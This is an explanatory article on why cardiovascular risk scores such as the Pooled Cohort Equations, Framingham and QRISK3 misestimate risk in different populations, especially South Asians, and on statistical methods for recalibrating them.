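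The Pooled Cohort Equations were only about a year old when DeFilippis and colleagues tested them in MESA, but they were derived from cohorts that were decades old. The equations overestimated risk by up to 38% in the most recent years of follow-up of those same cohorts, and were more accurate in the earlier years. This is stronger evidence for an effect of time than the MESA result, because MESA's participants also differed from the source population in other ways. *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort* cites an analysis by Ridker and Cook in which the equations overestimated risk by 75% to 150% in three further cohorts.

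Better treatment may explain why the scores overestimated risk, since far more people now take statins and blood-pressure drugs. DeFilippis and colleagues tested this by restricting the analysis to participants who had never reported taking aspirin or drugs for cholesterol or blood pressure, and had never had a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery. All the scores overestimated risk even more in this group, so they concluded that treatment did not explain the error. But they recognised that people who go ten years without needing any of these treatments are likely to be healthier than their scores suggest. This weakens the test because it would hide a real effect of treatment among the other participants.

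MESA might also have missed some heart attacks and strokes. DeFilippis and colleagues checked claims records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, for 3,175 participants. They found 16 possible events that the study had not recorded, in addition to 160 that it had. Even if all 16 were real, they could not account for errors of 67% and 86%. In REGARDS, another American cohort, Muntner and colleagues found less overestimation among people over 65 once they added events from Medicare claims. DeFilippis and colleagues object that billing records include false cases and that the REGARDS test covered only five years.

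MESA's volunteers may also have been healthier than average. DeFilippis and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because volunteers also supplied the data used to develop the scores. They also point to a study of randomly selected adults in Germany's Ruhr area, enrolled between 2000 and 2003, in which a Framingham score overestimated risk more than twofold.

Where people live also seems to affect their risk. Among patients with cardiovascular risk factors at one Californian health system, 4.46% of 51,006 East Asians had a coronary event within ten years, compared with 6.29% of white patients. The East Asian rate was about 30% lower, whereas the rate among Liu's Chinese men was more than 80% lower than among the Framingham men. The studies counted different events in different periods, and emigrants differ from people who stay. Still, the much smaller gap in California suggests that much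 of the Chinese men's lower risk came from living conditions in China at the time, and would not hold for Chinese people everywhere or indefinitely.

### More stroke and less coronary disease

The mix of diseases also differs between populations. In 2019, CHD and stroke together caused about 87% of cardiovascular deaths in East Asia, and stroke caused more than half of those. An American score that predicts only CHD will therefore overestimate risk there, even if the total burden of cardiovascular disease is no lower than in America. This may be one reason the Framingham CHD score overestimated risk several times over in Asian men, while the Pooled Cohort Equations, which include stroke, came close on average but varied widely in accuracy between studies.

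The mix of CHD and stroke in a population can change the weights in a combined score as well as the overall level of risk. For example, suppose high cholesterol multiplies the hazard of CHD by 1.5 and has no effect on stroke. If 80% of events among people with normal cholesterol are CHD, high cholesterol multiplies the combined hazard by 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2, or 1.4. If only 30% are CHD, it multiplies the combined hazard by 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7, or 1.15. Cholesterol has the same effect on CHD in both populations, but its weight in a combined score is less than half as large in the second.

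Many strokes in Japan are haemorrhages or other types that high cholesterol does not cause. The Japan Atherosclerosis Society therefore based its 2017 cholesterol targets on a score that predicted only CHD. In 2022 it switched to a score that also predicts strokes caused by fatty deposits in the arteries, but no other type.

### Counting events, and deaths from other causes

Mismatched event definitions inflate some of the published errors, as in Korea, but they are not the main cause. Damen and colleagues tried to include only studies that counted the events each score was meant to predict. They made an exception for the 1998 Framingham score, which also predicts angina, and accepted studies that counted only heart attacks and coronary deaths. This mismatch should have made the score appear to overpredict more than the 2001 guideline's version, which predicts only those two outcomes, but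 the pooled ratio of predicted to observed events among men was about 1.7 for both.

Deaths from other causes have a clearer effect. A standard Cox model treats people who die of other causes as dropouts and so overestimates risk, mainly in old age. To measure this effect, Livingstone and colleagues built CRISK, a model that uses the same risk factors as QRISK3 but allows for other deaths. The C-index barely changed, at 0.863 in women for both models and 0.833 against 0.832 in men. Calibration improved, but CRISK still overestimated risk among older people and those with several illnesses. Adding a measure of other illnesses, which helps to predict who will die of something else, almost eliminated the overestimate among older women.

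## Do the scores underestimate risk in South Asians?

Most of the errors described so far were overestimates, but for people of South Asian origin (with family from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka or neighbouring countries), the main worry is that the scores underestimate risk. In *Drivers of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease in South Asians*, Patel, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) estimate that South Asians in Britain and the United States have about double the risk of white people. The Hospitalist cites earlier estimates of 1.7 to 4 times.

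Part of the excess risk in South Asians comes from diabetes and other conditions that a score already includes, so a doubled risk does not mean that the score will underestimate it by half. Measuring the remaining error requires a cohort that includes South Asians and white people from the same place, studied in the same way.

### The SABRE cohort

The best-known British cohort of this kind is SABRE (Southall And Brent REvisited), in west London. Between 1988 and 1991 its investigators enrolled people aged 40 to 69, most of them chosen at random from general practitioners' lists and the rest from workplaces. All the South Asians were migrants, and nine in ten came from India. *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease* reports ten years of follow-up for 3,821 people (1,866 white Europeans, 1,377 South Asians and 578 African Caribbeans), none of whom took statins at the start.

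The investigators had enough data to calculate scores for 3,674 participants, including 1,317 South Asians. They used the 1991 Framingham equation and QRISK2, the forerunner of QRISK3, and counted heart attacks, angina, strokes, transient ischaemic attacks and procedures to reopen or bypass a coronary artery as events. A first event occurred in 465 people, and the rate was highest among South Asians.

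| Group | QRISK2, predicted-to-observed ratio (95% interval) | Framingham, predicted-to-observed ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| European men | 0.78 (0.72–0.85) | 0.99 (0.96–1.00) |
| South Asian men | 0.71 (0.64–0.78) | 0.93 (0.88–0.96) |
| African Caribbean men | 0.95 (0.80–1.00) | 1.52 (1.24–2.06) |
| European women | 0.73 (0.57–0.88) | 0.74 (0.57–0.88) |
| South Asian women | 0.52 (0.34–0.72) | 0.43 (0.25–0.63) |
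| African Caribbean women | 1.22 (1.04–1.84) | 1.24 (1.07–2.00) |

Framingham's good result for South Asian men is partly artificial, because the investigators had multiplied those men's scores by 1.4, as British guidelines had advised. Without the multiplier, the ratio would have been about 0.66, meaning the equation would have predicted about two-thirds of South Asian men's risk while predicting European men's risk almost exactly. Women's scores had no multiplier, and applying the same one to South Asian women would have raised their ratio only from 0.43 to 0.60.

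QRISK2 already took account of ethnicity, so it did not need a multiplier. It underestimated the risk of South Asian men by 29%, but it also underestimated the risk of European men by 22%, so most of the underestimate for South Asian men was unrelated to their ethnicity. Some of it was probably due to the age of the data. The investigators used the January 2012 version of QRISK2, which its developers had fitted to recent patient records, on people who joined the study more than 20 years earlier, when cardiovascular disease was more common in Britain. Chauhan, Sahota and colleagues (2026), in *Dyslipidaemia and cardiovascular risk*, report that the rate of new atherosclerotic disease in the UK has fallen by 30% in the last two decades.

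Among women the gap between the two groups was wider, at 0.52 against 0.73, but the figures are imprecise because SABRE had scores for only 241 South Asian women, 30 of whom had an event. At the 20% threshold then in use, QRISK2 classified 10 of these 30 women as high-risk and Framingham classified 13. With so few events, QRISK2's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 51%. The investigators urged caution about the results for women.

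Missing data may also have lowered the predictions. The investigators lacked data on family history for many participants and on kidney disease for all, and in the main analysis they assumed that nobody had a family history or kidney disease. When they repeated the analysis on survivors who had supplied their parents' history, both scores still clearly underestimated South Asian women's risk. A stricter definition of CHD that excluded unconfirmed angina and events reported only by the participant gave similar results.

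The scores ranked South Asians by risk at least as well as Europeans. The area under the curve, a measure much like the C-index, was 0.73 for South Asian men on both scores, against 0.70 and 0.71 for European men. As with Framingham in East Asia, the ranking was tolerable but the predicted level of risk was wrong, in this case too low.

### From one multiplier to separate groups

The multiplier of 1.4 came from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. Earlier British studies had found that the Framingham equation predicted no difference in risk between South Asians and white Europeans, although South Asians had more heart disease. NICE therefore told doctors to multiply a South Asian man's score by 1.4, so he reached the 20% threshold with an unadjusted score of about 14%. The rule did not apply to women,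 and it had not been tested before the SABRE investigators examined it. They suggested that women might need a multiplier too.

The Joint British Societies, a group of professional bodies that issued their own guidelines, declined to adopt an adjustment for South Asians because they considered that diabetes explained the excess of coronary disease in South Asians. In SABRE, diabetes affected 19% of South Asian men and 6% of European men, and 16% of South Asian women and 4% of European women. However, the Framingham equation already includes diabetes. If diabetes explained the whole excess, and carried the same extra risk in both groups, the unadjusted equation should have been about as accurate for South Asian men as for European men. But in SABRE it would have underestimated South Asian men's risk by a third.

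Data from many more people also count against the diabetes explanation. QRISK2 introduced a term for ethnic origin in 2008, with separate categories for Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi patients. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, re-estimated these terms for QRISK3, which has nine ethnic categories. The hazard ratios below compare each group with white patients of the same age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes, deprivation and other risk factors. The last two columns apply these ratios to a person whose white counterpart has a ten-year risk of 7%.

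| Group | Hazard ratio, women | Hazard ratio, men | Risk, women | Risk, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Indian | 1.32 | 1.32 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Pakistani | 1.76 | 1.61 | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Bangladeshi | 1.35 | 1.70 | 9.3% | 11.6% |

NICE now recommends QRISK3 and advises doctors to offer a statin at a risk of 10% or more if lifestyle changes fail or are unsuitable. In this example, only the Pakistani patients and the Bangladeshi man reach that threshold. A single multiplier of 1.4 would have given all six South Asians a risk of 9.8%, below the threshold. SCORE2, the European score, has no term for ethnicity, so doctors who use it have to adjust a South Asian patient's result separately.

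Chauhan and colleagues argue that QRISK3 probably still underestimates risk in South Asians, especially women, because they made up less than 5% of the people whose data were used to develop it. That percentage is right but somewhat misleading, because it amounts to about 320,000 Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi patients, more than 200 times as many as SABRE had. The estimates for their ethnic terms are therefore precise, with a 95% interval of 1.66 to 1.87 for Pakistani women. The small share matters more for the other weights. QRISK3 uses one weight for cholesterol and one for diabetes in every ethnic group, and those weights mostly reflect white patients. If diabetes does more harm to South Asians, the ethnic term can correct their average risk, but the score will still be too low for South Asians with diabetes and too high for those without.

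QRISK3 underestimated overall risk in its developers' validation data, where the mean predicted risk was 4.7% in women and 6.4% in men, against observed risks of 5.8% and 7.5%. But Fernando and De Silva (2026), in *Are Current Lipid Guidelines Adequate for South Asian Patients?*, cite a test in UK Biobank, a large cohort of British volunteers, in which QRISK3 overestimated risk. Neither result is specific to South Asians.

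QR4, the successor that the same group published in 2024, keeps the three South Asian categories. Its developers had the records of about 603,000 Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi patients, 6% of the total. QRISK3 counted patients with no recorded ethnicity as white, whereas for QR4 Hippisley-Cox and colleagues estimated the missing ethnicities statistically from the rest of each patient's record. The change probably matters little for the South Asian terms, because few of these patients are likely to be South Asian.

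### Why the risk is higher

An ethnicity term corrects for a group's extra risk but doesn't explain it. Researchers have several partial explanations, most of which involve factors that the scores measure poorly or leave out.

At the same body mass index, South Asians have more fat around the internal organs than white people, and this fat is linked to insulin resistance and diabetes. Patel and colleagues report that South Asians with a body mass index of 23.9 develop diabetes as often as white people with an index of 30.0, the usual cut-off for obesity. A score that includes body mass index, such as QRISK3, will therefore tend to underestimate risk in fairly slim South Asians. *Cardiovascular risk assessment in South and Middle-East Asians* points out that neither Framingham nor SCORE includes waist measurements.

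Blood fats differ as well. South Asians' LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind and the main target of treatment, is usually similar to white people's or lower. But they tend to have less of the protective HDL cholesterol and more triglycerides. They also have higher levels of lipoprotein(a), a particle similar to LDL that raises the risk of heart disease. None of the common scores include it. Chauhan and colleagues attribute about 90% of a person's lipoprotein(a) level to genes, and note that South Asian migrants have levels similar to those of people in their countries of origin.

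Genes alone cannot explain South Asians' risk, because risk factors vary greatly among them. According to Patel and colleagues, diabetes affects 3.0% of people in Nepal, 8.3% in India and 9.6% in Bangladesh, and it is 2.4 times as common in Indian cities as in rural India. The figures are higher among emigrants, at 12.4% for Indians and 22.6% for Bangladeshis. A correction to a score that suits Bangladeshis in London may therefore be wrong for Indians in California or villagers in Andhra Pradesh.

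American results differ from British ones in part because American scores have no South Asian term. Mantri, Merchant and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of the pooled cohort equation in South Asians*, tested the Pooled Cohort Equations in a large health system. Among South Asians rated as low-risk, the equations predicted that 1.8% would have an event within ten years, but 4.9% did. Among those already taking statins, the predicted rate was 2.58% and the actual rate was 8.43%. Doctors often prescribe statins because of concerns about a patient that the score doesn't cover, which would widen that gap.

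Fernando and De Silva say the equations have both overestimated and underestimated risk in South Asians, with the worst underestimates among people at low and borderline risk. A calibration slope below 1 would produce this pattern, and a flat multiplier would correct only the underestimates. American guidelines now use PREVENT, which generally predicts lower risks than the older equations. The guidelines treat South Asian ancestry as a reason to lean towards treatment but attach no number to it. Fernando and De Silva found no dedicated test of PREVENT in South Asians, although AJMC's *PREVENT Equations Accurately Predict 10-Year CVD Risk Across Diverse Groups* (2026) describes results for several Asian American groups.

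### People living in India

Most South Asians live in South Asia, and Fernando and De Silva report that no one has validated a risk equation for people living there. They warn against applying findings from emigrants, who differ in diet, income and access to care and may have been healthier than average when they left. Even among emigrant communities, the scores do not always underestimate risk. In one Singaporean cohort, for example, the local version of the Framingham score overestimated Indian men's risk.

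Few Indian studies have followed people for long enough to compare predictions with events. *Comparison of the performance of cardiovascular risk prediction tools in rural India* (Birhanu, Zengin and colleagues, 2024) did so in the Rishi Valley in Andhra Pradesh. It followed 2,333 people aged 40 to 74 with no previous cardiovascular disease, and 102 had an event. The observed five-year risk was 4.4% (95% interval 3.6% to 5.3%). The WHO charts underestimated it, and an Australian score overestimated it, particularly in men. Globorisk, a score with a separate version for each country, came closest.

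Globorisk came closest, but it was still not accurate. Its C-index was only 0.68 for the version that uses blood tests and 0.69 for the version that does not. The researchers also tested agreement between predicted and observed risk and reported a p-value of 0.003 for each version. In the usual calibration test, a value that low means that the predictions and events differ by more than chance would explain. The study's 102 events are about half the minimum that Van Calster and colleagues cite for a precise calibration curve.

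The way the researchers identified events adds more uncertainty. Most deaths in India happen at home without a medical certificate, so the researchers relied on verbal autopsy, in which an interviewer asks relatives about the dead person's symptoms and history. *Association of Hypertension and Diabetes with Ischemic Heart Disease and Stroke Mortality* cites an Indian study in which verbal autopsy correctly identified 75.0% of deaths from coronary heart disease and ruled the disease out in 92.7% of other deaths.

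Suppose 20 of 100 deaths are coronary. Verbal autopsy would identify 15 of them and wrongly classify about 6 of the other 80 as coronary, for a total of 21. The total is nearly right, so the average risk is too, but more than a quarter of the deaths counted as coronary had other causes. Such errors would make the risk ranking look less accurate and may explain part of Globorisk's modest C-index.

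The researchers relied on participants' own reports of events they survived. In a poor rural area, some people who have a heart attack or stroke never see a doctor and may not know they had one. If many events were missed, the true risk was above 4.4%, which would make the WHO charts less accurate than they appeared and the Australian score more accurate.

Other Indian work compares scores with one another rather than with cardiovascular events. *Comparison of laboratory-based and non-laboratory-based WHO and GLOBORISK CVD risk scores* found that the versions with and without blood tests gave similar results in an Indian cohort, and that people with higher scores had more signs of early artery disease. But two versions can agree and both be wrong about the level of risk, and the paper calls for testing the scores against actual events.

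### The 2026 study of heart-attack patients

In April 2026 the Indian press reported that heart risk calculators miss most Indians who go on to have a heart attack. The reports were based on a study of 4,975 patients aged 40 to 79 admitted to hospital with a first heart attack. Researchers from the Govind Ballabh Pant Institute in Delhi and other centres used each patient's blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes status and smoking history from before the attack to calculate the risk that five scores would have predicted. The scores were Framingham, the Pooled Cohort Equations, the WHO charts, PREVENT and JBS3, a British calculator.

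According to NDTV's *Most Heart Risk Calculators Fail To Flag Heart Attacks In Indians*, some of the scores rated about 20% of the patients as high-risk, and the Pooled Cohort Equations rated only 12.3% as high-risk. The researchers concluded that the scores underestimate risk in Indians and that India needs its own. Mohit Gupta, a cardiologist on the team, argued that the patients who weren't rated high-risk should have been, "especially since they went on to have a heart attack".

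The conclusion may be true, but these data cannot establish it. If a score correctly gives 100 people a 10% risk of a heart attack, ten of them will have one. In a study that enrols only those ten, the observed risk is 100% by design, so every score will seem to underestimate it.

Even if a score gave everyone exactly the right risk, most heart attacks would occur in people outside the high-risk group.

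| Category | People | True ten-year risk | Events | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 4% | 200 | 19% |
| Moderate | 4,000 | 15% | 600 | 57% |
| High (20% or more) | 1,000 | 25% | 250 | 24% |

More than three-quarters of the 1,050 events happen to people the score did not rate as high-risk. Each person in the high-risk group has a higher risk, but the moderate group is four times as large.

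If everyone's true risk were double the prediction, the three groups would have 400, 1,200 and 500 events, but their shares of the total would still be 19%, 57% and 24%. A researcher who saw only the patients could not tell this score from a perfect one.

SABRE shows the same effect in real people. QRISK2 rated 683 participants as high-risk, and 28% of them had an event, compared with 9% of the rest. Yet the rest had 58% of all the events because their group was more than four times as large. The problem also occurs in other populations. The Framingham equation, with its 30% threshold, missed most of the coronary events among the men of the 24 British towns. Newsreel Asia's *Heart Attack Prediction Tools Miss the Warning in Half of Cases* (2025) reports a similar finding from the United States for the Pooled Cohort Equations and PREVENT.

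To test calibration, the Delhi researchers would also have needed to know how many people in the same population had each score and did not have a heart attack. They did apply all five scores to the same patients, so the gap between 12.3% and about 20% reflects the scores and their cut-offs, not differences between patients. Treating only the high-risk category would have left about four in five of these patients untreated, partly because of the cut-off. With a threshold of 10%, like the one NICE uses, many people in the moderate category would qualify for treatment without any change to the scores.

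## How is a risk score recalibrated?

When a score ranks people well but misstates their risk, researchers can usually correct it without building a new one. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 papers of methodological advice and found broad agreement that researchers should start from an existing score if a reasonable one is available. Fitting a new score to a small sample discards what researchers have already learned from larger cohorts.

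The table lists the corrections from the lightest, which replaces two numbers, to the heaviest, which re-estimates every weight. "Log odds" is the logarithm of the odds of an event, as in PREVENT.

| Correction | New formula | Data needed | Error it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace S₀ and the risk-factor means | risk = 1 − new S₀^exp(LP − new mean LP) | Ten-year event rate and average risk factors in the target population | Level |
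| Refit the intercept | log odds = a + old log odds | Each person's old prediction and outcome | Level |
| Refit the intercept and slope | log odds = a + b × old log odds | The same, with more events | Level and spread |
| Re-estimate all weights | log odds = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … | Each person's risk factors and outcome, in a large cohort | Weights that differ between populations |
| Add predictors | log odds = a + b × old log odds + c × new factor | The same, plus the new factor for each person | Influences the score leaves out |

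### Correcting the level

The simplest way to recalibrate a Cox-based score is to replace S₀ and the mean LP with values from the target population and keep all the weights. In the earlier example, S₀ was 0.90 in the source population and 0.97 in the target population. Suppose also that people in the target population smoke more and have higher blood pressure, so that, according to the score's weights, the average person there has 1.5 times the hazard of the average person in the source population. Consider a patient in the target population whose risk factors give him 8 times the hazard of the average person in the source population.

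The original equation gives this patient a risk of 1 − 0.90^8, or 57%. Replacing only S₀ lowers it to 1 − 0.97^8, or 21.6%, which is still too high because 0.97 is the survival probability of the target population's average person, and the patient has only 8 ÷ 1.5 = 5.33 times that person's hazard. Replacing the mean as well gives a risk of 1 − 0.97^5.33, or 15.0%.

Replacing the two numbers multiplies everyone's hazard by the same constant, about 0.19 in this example. The correction therefore works only if the score is wrong by about the same proportion for people at high and low risk.

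The new S₀ is the probability that a person with an average linear predictor stays event-free. It is higher than the event-free share of the whole population, because a minority of people at very high risk pull the population's average risk above the average person's. Suppose that the linear predictor has a standard deviation of 1, roughly what the Pooled Cohort Equations' predictions for men in the Kailuan study imply. If S₀ is 0.97, the average person has a risk of 3%, but the population's average risk is 4.7%. A researcher who used the population's event-free share, 0.953, as S₀ would overstate everyone's hazard by nearly 60%. Li and colleagues avoided this error by fitting a Cox model with the linear predictor's weight fixed at 1, so that they estimated only the baseline.

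Where no cohort exists, researchers can take the event rate and the means from published death rates and health surveys. For scores that calculate log odds, they correct the level by adding a constant to the intercept, which requires individual outcomes. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) describes a model built on 409 clinic patients to identify prostate tumours unlikely to cause harm, which 20% of those patients had. Among 278 men whose cancer was found by screening, the share was 49%, and the model's predictions were far too low. The best correction was to add 2.58 to everyone's log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 13 and turns a prediction of 10% into 59%. The calibration slope was already 1.01, so the model needed no further correction.

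A higher event rate does not always require a new intercept. Vergouwe and colleagues also tested a model that predicts death after a brain injury. In the trials used to develop the model, 24% of patients had died, compared with 34% in the new sample, yet the original intercept was almost exactly right. The higher death rate was presumably due to the new patients' ages and injuries, which the model already included.

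The right constant can also vary within a country. *Adaptation of risk prediction equations for cardiovascular outcomes* (Yang, Chong and colleagues, 2024) applied equations from Hong Kong for people with type 2 diabetes to 32,053 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. Correcting the heart failure predictions required multiplying them by 0.82 at one hospital and by 0.36 at the other.

Estimating a single constant takes relatively few people. According to a formula in *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein, 2026), a study of about 3,700 people has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of one percentage point if the average risk is 5%.

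### Correcting the spread

If the predictions are too extreme, a researcher also multiplies the linear predictor by the calibration slope, b. This is called logistic recalibration, and its equivalent for a Cox-based score is:

risk = 1 − new S₀^exp(b × (LP − new mean LP))

With a slope of 0.65, the patient's relative hazard of 5.33 becomes 5.33^0.65, or 2.97. If S₀ stays at 0.97, his predicted risk falls from 15.0% to 1 − 0.97^2.97, or about 8.6%. He would no longer qualify for statins under a guideline that recommends them at 10%.

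In practice, researchers re-estimate S₀ together with the slope, because reducing the spread lowers the highest predictions by much more than it raises the lowest. In this example, with a standard deviation of 1, applying the slope alone would cut the average prediction from 4.7% to 3.7%, which is too low. Lowering S₀ to about 0.961 brings the average back to 4.7% and raises the patient's risk to 11.1%, above the threshold again.

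A slope is harder to estimate than a constant because it depends on how events are distributed between people at high and low risk. Maher, Teece and colleagues (2023), in *Using the kidney failure risk equation to predict end-stage kidney disease*, tested a score that predicts which patients with chronic kidney disease will need dialysis or a transplant within five years. Of the 2,728 South Asian patients, 104 needed one of these treatments. The estimated slope was 0.84, but the 95% interval ran from 0.69 to almost 1, so the true slope could have been close to the ideal value of 1 or well below it.

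Treatment complicates this correction, because a low slope may partly reflect statins given to high-risk people. The recalibrated score then predicts the risk of people who receive such treatment. A doctor who reads it as the patient's risk without treatment might withhold the drugs that made the prediction low. Binuya and colleagues found no guidance on updating a score in this situation.

### Why the ranking stays the same

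Changing the slope, like changing S₀, leaves the C-index unchanged. Multiplying every man's log odds by the same positive slope and adding the same constant keeps the men in the same order, as *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains.

Applying the same correction to everyone keeps them in the same order of risk, but researchers usually recalibrate men and women separately. In the Kailuan study, the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated men's risk by 54% and women's by 18%. Suppose the equations give a man a risk of 10% and a woman a risk of 9%. Dividing his risk by 1.54 and hers by 1.18 gives 6.5% and 7.6%, so her estimated risk is now higher than his. The C-index for men and women together can therefore change even though it stays the same within each sex.

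Correcting each band separately can also change how patients rank by risk. When one constant was not enough, Yang and colleagues used a different one for each band. For strokes at one hospital, they multiplied predictions of up to 8% by 0.58, those between 8% and 11% by 0.48, and higher ones by 0.63. An original risk of 8% becomes 4.7%, while one of 9% becomes 4.4%. A single slope corrects high and low risks by different amounts without reversing their order.

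### Level and spread in the Kailuan study

Li and colleagues tested both corrections on the 79,497 adults of the Kailuan study. They estimated the corrections separately for men and women in 47,940 randomly chosen participants and checked the results in the other 31,557.

The figures below for the original scores come from the whole cohort, and those for the recalibrated versions come from the 31,557 people held back for testing. "Average error" is the average gap, in percentage points, between a person's predicted risk and the observed risk of people with similar predictions.

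| Score and version | Predicted-to-observed ratio | Calibration slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations, men: original | 1.54 | 0.653 | 3.6 |
| New S₀ and means | 1.02 | 0.655 | 1.5 |
| New S₀, means and slope | 1.00 | 1.005 | 0.3 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations, women: original | 1.18 | 0.655 | 1.2 |
| New S₀ and means | 1.04 | 0.629 | 1.2 |
| New S₀, means and slope | 1.04 | 0.937 | 0.4 |
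| China-PAR, women: original | 1.93 | 0.957 | 2.6 |
| New S₀ and means | 1.04 | 0.954 | 0.3 |
| New S₀, means and slope | 1.03 | 0.996 | 0.3 |

Replacing S₀ and the means corrected the Pooled Cohort Equations' average prediction for men but left the calibration slope at about 0.65, so the equations still predicted too much risk for men with the highest predicted risks and too little for men with the lowest. Logistic recalibration brought the slope to 1.005 and cut the average error to 0.3 percentage points. The C-index was 0.677 with either correction.

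Among women, the right correction depended on the score. For the Pooled Cohort Equations, correcting the level did not reduce the average error, because most of it came from the spread of the predicted risks. China-PAR had a good slope but the wrong level, so replacing S₀ and the means was enough.

Li and colleagues define "mean calibration" as predicted risk divided by observed risk, but their figures appear to be observed risk divided by predicted risk. For example, they report 1.294 for PREVENT in men and call it an underestimate, which is correct only if observed risk is the numerator. They report 0.651 for the Pooled Cohort Equations in men and describe it as an overestimate of 34.9%, but that percentage is how far observed risk fell below predicted risk. Measured the usual way, relative to observed risk, predictions were 1 ÷ 0.651 = 1.54 times the observed risk, an overestimate of about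 54%. Likewise, the "48.2%" they report for China-PAR in women is an overestimate of about 93%.

PREVENT still underestimated men's risk by about 6% after recalibration. A likely reason is that Li and colleagues recalibrated it with logistic regression, which counts people who died of other causes or dropped out as having had no event, and then compared its predictions with a Kaplan–Meier estimate of the observed risk, which is higher.

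Treatment at the start of the study was too rare to explain much of the low slopes. Fewer than 1% of participants took cholesterol-lowering drugs and 11% took blood pressure drugs, although others may have started treatment later. The test also provides little evidence of how the recalibrated scores would perform elsewhere in China, because the participants held back for it came from the same community and period as the rest.

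### Re-estimating all the weights

Logistic recalibration changes the level and spread of the predicted risks but keeps the relative sizes of the weights. If smoking counts for half as much as it should compared with age, it still will afterwards. To correct that, a researcher has to refit the equation with the same risk factors but new weights.

In a small sample, the new weights may be worse than the old ones because they partly reflect chance (overfitting). Vergouwe and colleagues re-estimated all seven weights of the prostate model on the 278 screened men. The weight for one biopsy grade moved from −0.30 to +0.37, and another moved from −0.05 to −1.74. The researchers estimated that the new model would have a slope of 0.86 in further patients, so its predictions would be too extreme. With only the first 100 men, the slope was 0.76. The original weights with a new intercept had a slope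 of 1.01 and the same C-index, 0.75.

In *Re-estimation improved the performance of two Framingham cardiovascular risk equations*, Wallisch, Heinze and colleagues (2020) re-estimated the 1991 and 2008 Framingham equations and the Pooled Cohort Equations for Austria. They had data on 1,684,012 people aged 30 to 79 from a national health-screening programme, so overfitting was not a concern. They re-estimated the equations on two-thirds of these people and tested the results on the rest. They predicted risk over five years because the records did not cover ten years.

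The original Framingham equations overestimated risk in Austria, and the Pooled Cohort Equations underestimated it. Re-estimating the weights for the same risk factors on data from over a million people changed them considerably. Age counted for more in the Framingham equations, and every factor counted for less in the Pooled Cohort Equations, especially smoking. Yet the C-index, which measures how well a score ranks people by risk, rose by only 0.005 to 0.020. For men on the Pooled Cohort Equations, it rose from 0.715 to 0.725.

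The change in predicted risk was much larger. Wallisch and colleagues sorted people into seven categories of five-year risk, from below 1.25% to 10% or more. The re-estimated Pooled Cohort Equations moved 64.1% of people to a higher category and only 0.4% to a lower one. Nearly all of these moves were upward, which suggests that most of the change came from correcting the overall level of predicted risk. A new S₀ could also have done this.

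Re-estimating the weights separated people whom no change to S₀ could have separated. The original 2008 Framingham equation put 101,442 people in the 1.25% to 2.49% risk category. The re-estimated equation moved 60,326 of them down, and their observed risk was 1.04%. It moved 743 up by two categories, and their observed risk was 5.24%. But it still underestimated risk in people with diabetes.

Researchers with less data can compromise by adjusting the recalibrated weights and penalising large changes. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017) do this in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*. They start from the recalibrated predictions and estimate how far each weight should depart from its recalibrated value. Because of the penalty, a weight moves far only if the data strongly support it. In their example, a model for early pregnancies that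 doctors could not locate by ultrasound, the penalty improved calibration.

### Adding predictors

A researcher can keep the old score as a single input and estimate a weight for a new factor alongside it. Li and colleagues did this with two blood measurements, one related to insulin resistance and the other to inflammation. Both were associated with heart attacks and strokes after adjusting for the original scores, but adding them did not significantly raise any score's C-index.

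Much of the improvement in the calibration curves would probably have appeared without the blood tests, although Li and colleagues counted it in favour of the new measurements. They fitted and tested the extended scores on the same people, so the average prediction was bound to be about right. Their method also estimated a new weight for the old score, which corrects the spread of the predictions.

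A new predictor improves the ranking only if its value differs between the people being ranked. When Maher and colleagues added South Asian ethnicity to the kidney equation, the C-index stayed at 0.908 among white patients and 0.954 among South Asian patients, because everyone within each group has the same value for ethnicity. The new term only shifts the group's level of risk.

Re-estimating the weights, and letting those for two kidney measurements differ between the groups, improved the ranking of patients slightly. The C-index rose to 0.919 in white patients and 0.957 in South Asian patients. But the predicted level of risk was no more accurate for white patients, the larger group. The new equation predicted about 11% fewer cases than occurred among them, compared with about 7% too many after correcting only the baseline.

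### How to choose a correction

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* advises researchers to measure a score's performance in the new population before changing it. If the average predicted risk is wrong but the calibration slope is near 1, a new baseline or intercept is enough. A slope far from 1 requires logistic recalibration. If the errors vary irregularly across the range of predictions, the weights probably differ between the populations, and researchers may have to re-estimate them.

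These judgements are difficult in a small sample, where an odd slope could be chance. Vergouwe and colleagues therefore proposed closed testing, a fixed sequence of comparisons that limits the chance of making an unnecessary change. The researcher fits every version of the model to the new data. At each stage, a likelihood ratio test measures whether the model with re-estimated weights fits better than a simpler version by more than its extra freedom would produce by chance:

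1. Compare the re-estimated model with the original. If it is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the version that has a new intercept. If it is not significantly better, use the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the version that has a new intercept and slope. If it is not significantly better, use that version. If it is, use the re-estimated weights.

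For the prostate model, the re-estimated version was significantly better than the original (p < 0.001) but not than the version with a new intercept (p = 0.40), so the procedure selected the new intercept. A researcher who made only the first comparison would have adopted the overfitted weights. For the brain-injury model, with 822 patients, the procedure selected re-estimation, which raised the C-index from 0.84 to 0.85.

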